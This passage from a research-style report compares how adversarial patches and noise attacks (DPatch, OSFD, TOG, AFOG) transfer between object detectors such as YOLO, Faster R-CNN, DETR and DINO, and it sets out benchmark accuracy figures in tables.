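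Most of the attacks are meant to hide people by attaching a patch to every person in the image. Zheng and colleagues trained separate patches for each detector. The table gives AP for "person" at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent, for some of the detectors without any defence. Scores under attack are averages over the patches.

| Detector | Type | Clean | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | one-stage | 95.58 | 65.14 |
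| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 96.92 | 46.37 |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | 97.20 | 28.89 |
| YOLOv3 | one-stage | 96.87 | 28.40 |
| SSD | one-stage | 81.28 | 16.59 |
| Deformable DETR | transformer | 92.23 | 4.56 |

Under attack, Faster R-CNN had the second-highest score of all 11 detectors. Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN and uses the same kind of proposal stage, scored 17 points lower, about the same as YOLOv3. Having a proposal stage therefore does not seem to determine how well a detector withstands these patches.

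Deformable DETR, the most vulnerable detector in the benchmark, belongs to a family of detectors that have no RPN. They predict a set of boxes directly with a transformer, whose attention layers can combine information from distant parts of the image. A patch can therefore be effective against a detector without a proposal stage. But because every person carried a patch, the low score does not show that Deformable DETR is especially sensitive to patches far from an object.

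One attack in the benchmark instead tries to get a patch detected as a person. Zheng and colleagues trained the patch on YOLOv2 and pasted it into pictures without people, with sides of 30 to 80 pixels. The attack scored 35.43 on YOLOv2 and 23.36 on YOLOv3, but only 10.59 on Faster R-CNN and 1.78 on Mask R-CNN, where a higher score means a more successful attack. Getting the patch recognized as an object is also part of DPatch's objective, and in this test that effect transferred poorly from YOLO to two-stage detectors. In the DPatch paper, by contrast, a patch trained on YOLO to be detected as a person reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy to almost zero.

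Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, excluded patches because the size of a visible patch is not comparable with the strength of faint noise. Their survey lists DPatch and R-AP, the noise attack on the RPN, but they tested neither. Their results are still relevant to whether a proposal stage affects how well attacks transfer.

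The most effective attack in their tests was OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features with noise over the whole image. When they computed the noise on Faster R-CNN and applied it to other detectors, mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 fell by these shares of its clean value:

| Detector | Type | Image network | Fall in mAP, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | ResNet-50 | 95.7 |
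| FCOS | one-stage | ResNet-50 | 96.7 |
| DETR | transformer | ResNet-50 | 93.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | Swin-T | 77.6 |
| YOLOv3 | one-stage | DarkNet-53 | 70.4 |
| YOLOX | one-stage | CSPNet | 70.2 |
| DINO | transformer | Swin-L | 15.4 |

The scores of FCOS and DETR, which use the same image network as Faster R-CNN but have no RPN, fell about as much as Faster R-CNN's. The score of Mask R-CNN, which has an RPN but a different image network, fell less. This agrees with the older transfer tests, in which sharing an image network mattered more than sharing a proposal stage. A shared image network is not essential, though, since noise computed on YOLOv3, which has neither Faster R-CNN's RPN nor its image network, lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 90.7 per cent.

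Earlier attacks did not typically transfer this well. Winter and colleagues considered TOG, a 2020 method that uses the gradients of the detector's loss. Its untargeted version lowered the mAP of the YOLOv3 it was made for from 78.72 to 1.88, but lowered that of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84 to 59.47. This makes DPatch's nearly perfect transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in 2018 look even more unusual.

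DINO, the most accurate detector in the benchmark, lost at most 40.2 per cent of its score. That loss came from noise made on a Mask R-CNN whose image network, like DINO's, is from the Swin family. This is consistent with Deformable DETR's collapse in the patch benchmark, because Zheng and colleagues attacked Deformable DETR directly, whereas Winter and colleagues used DETR and DINO in their main tests only as targets for noise made on other detectors.

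A direct attack can also disable DETR. Winter and colleagues used AFOG, a recent method that computes its noise on the transformer itself, and reduced DETR's mAP from about 80 to 13.23 per cent. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56 per cent. The noise was almost as sensitive to resizing as the patches Hartnett and colleagues had made for Faster R-CNN.
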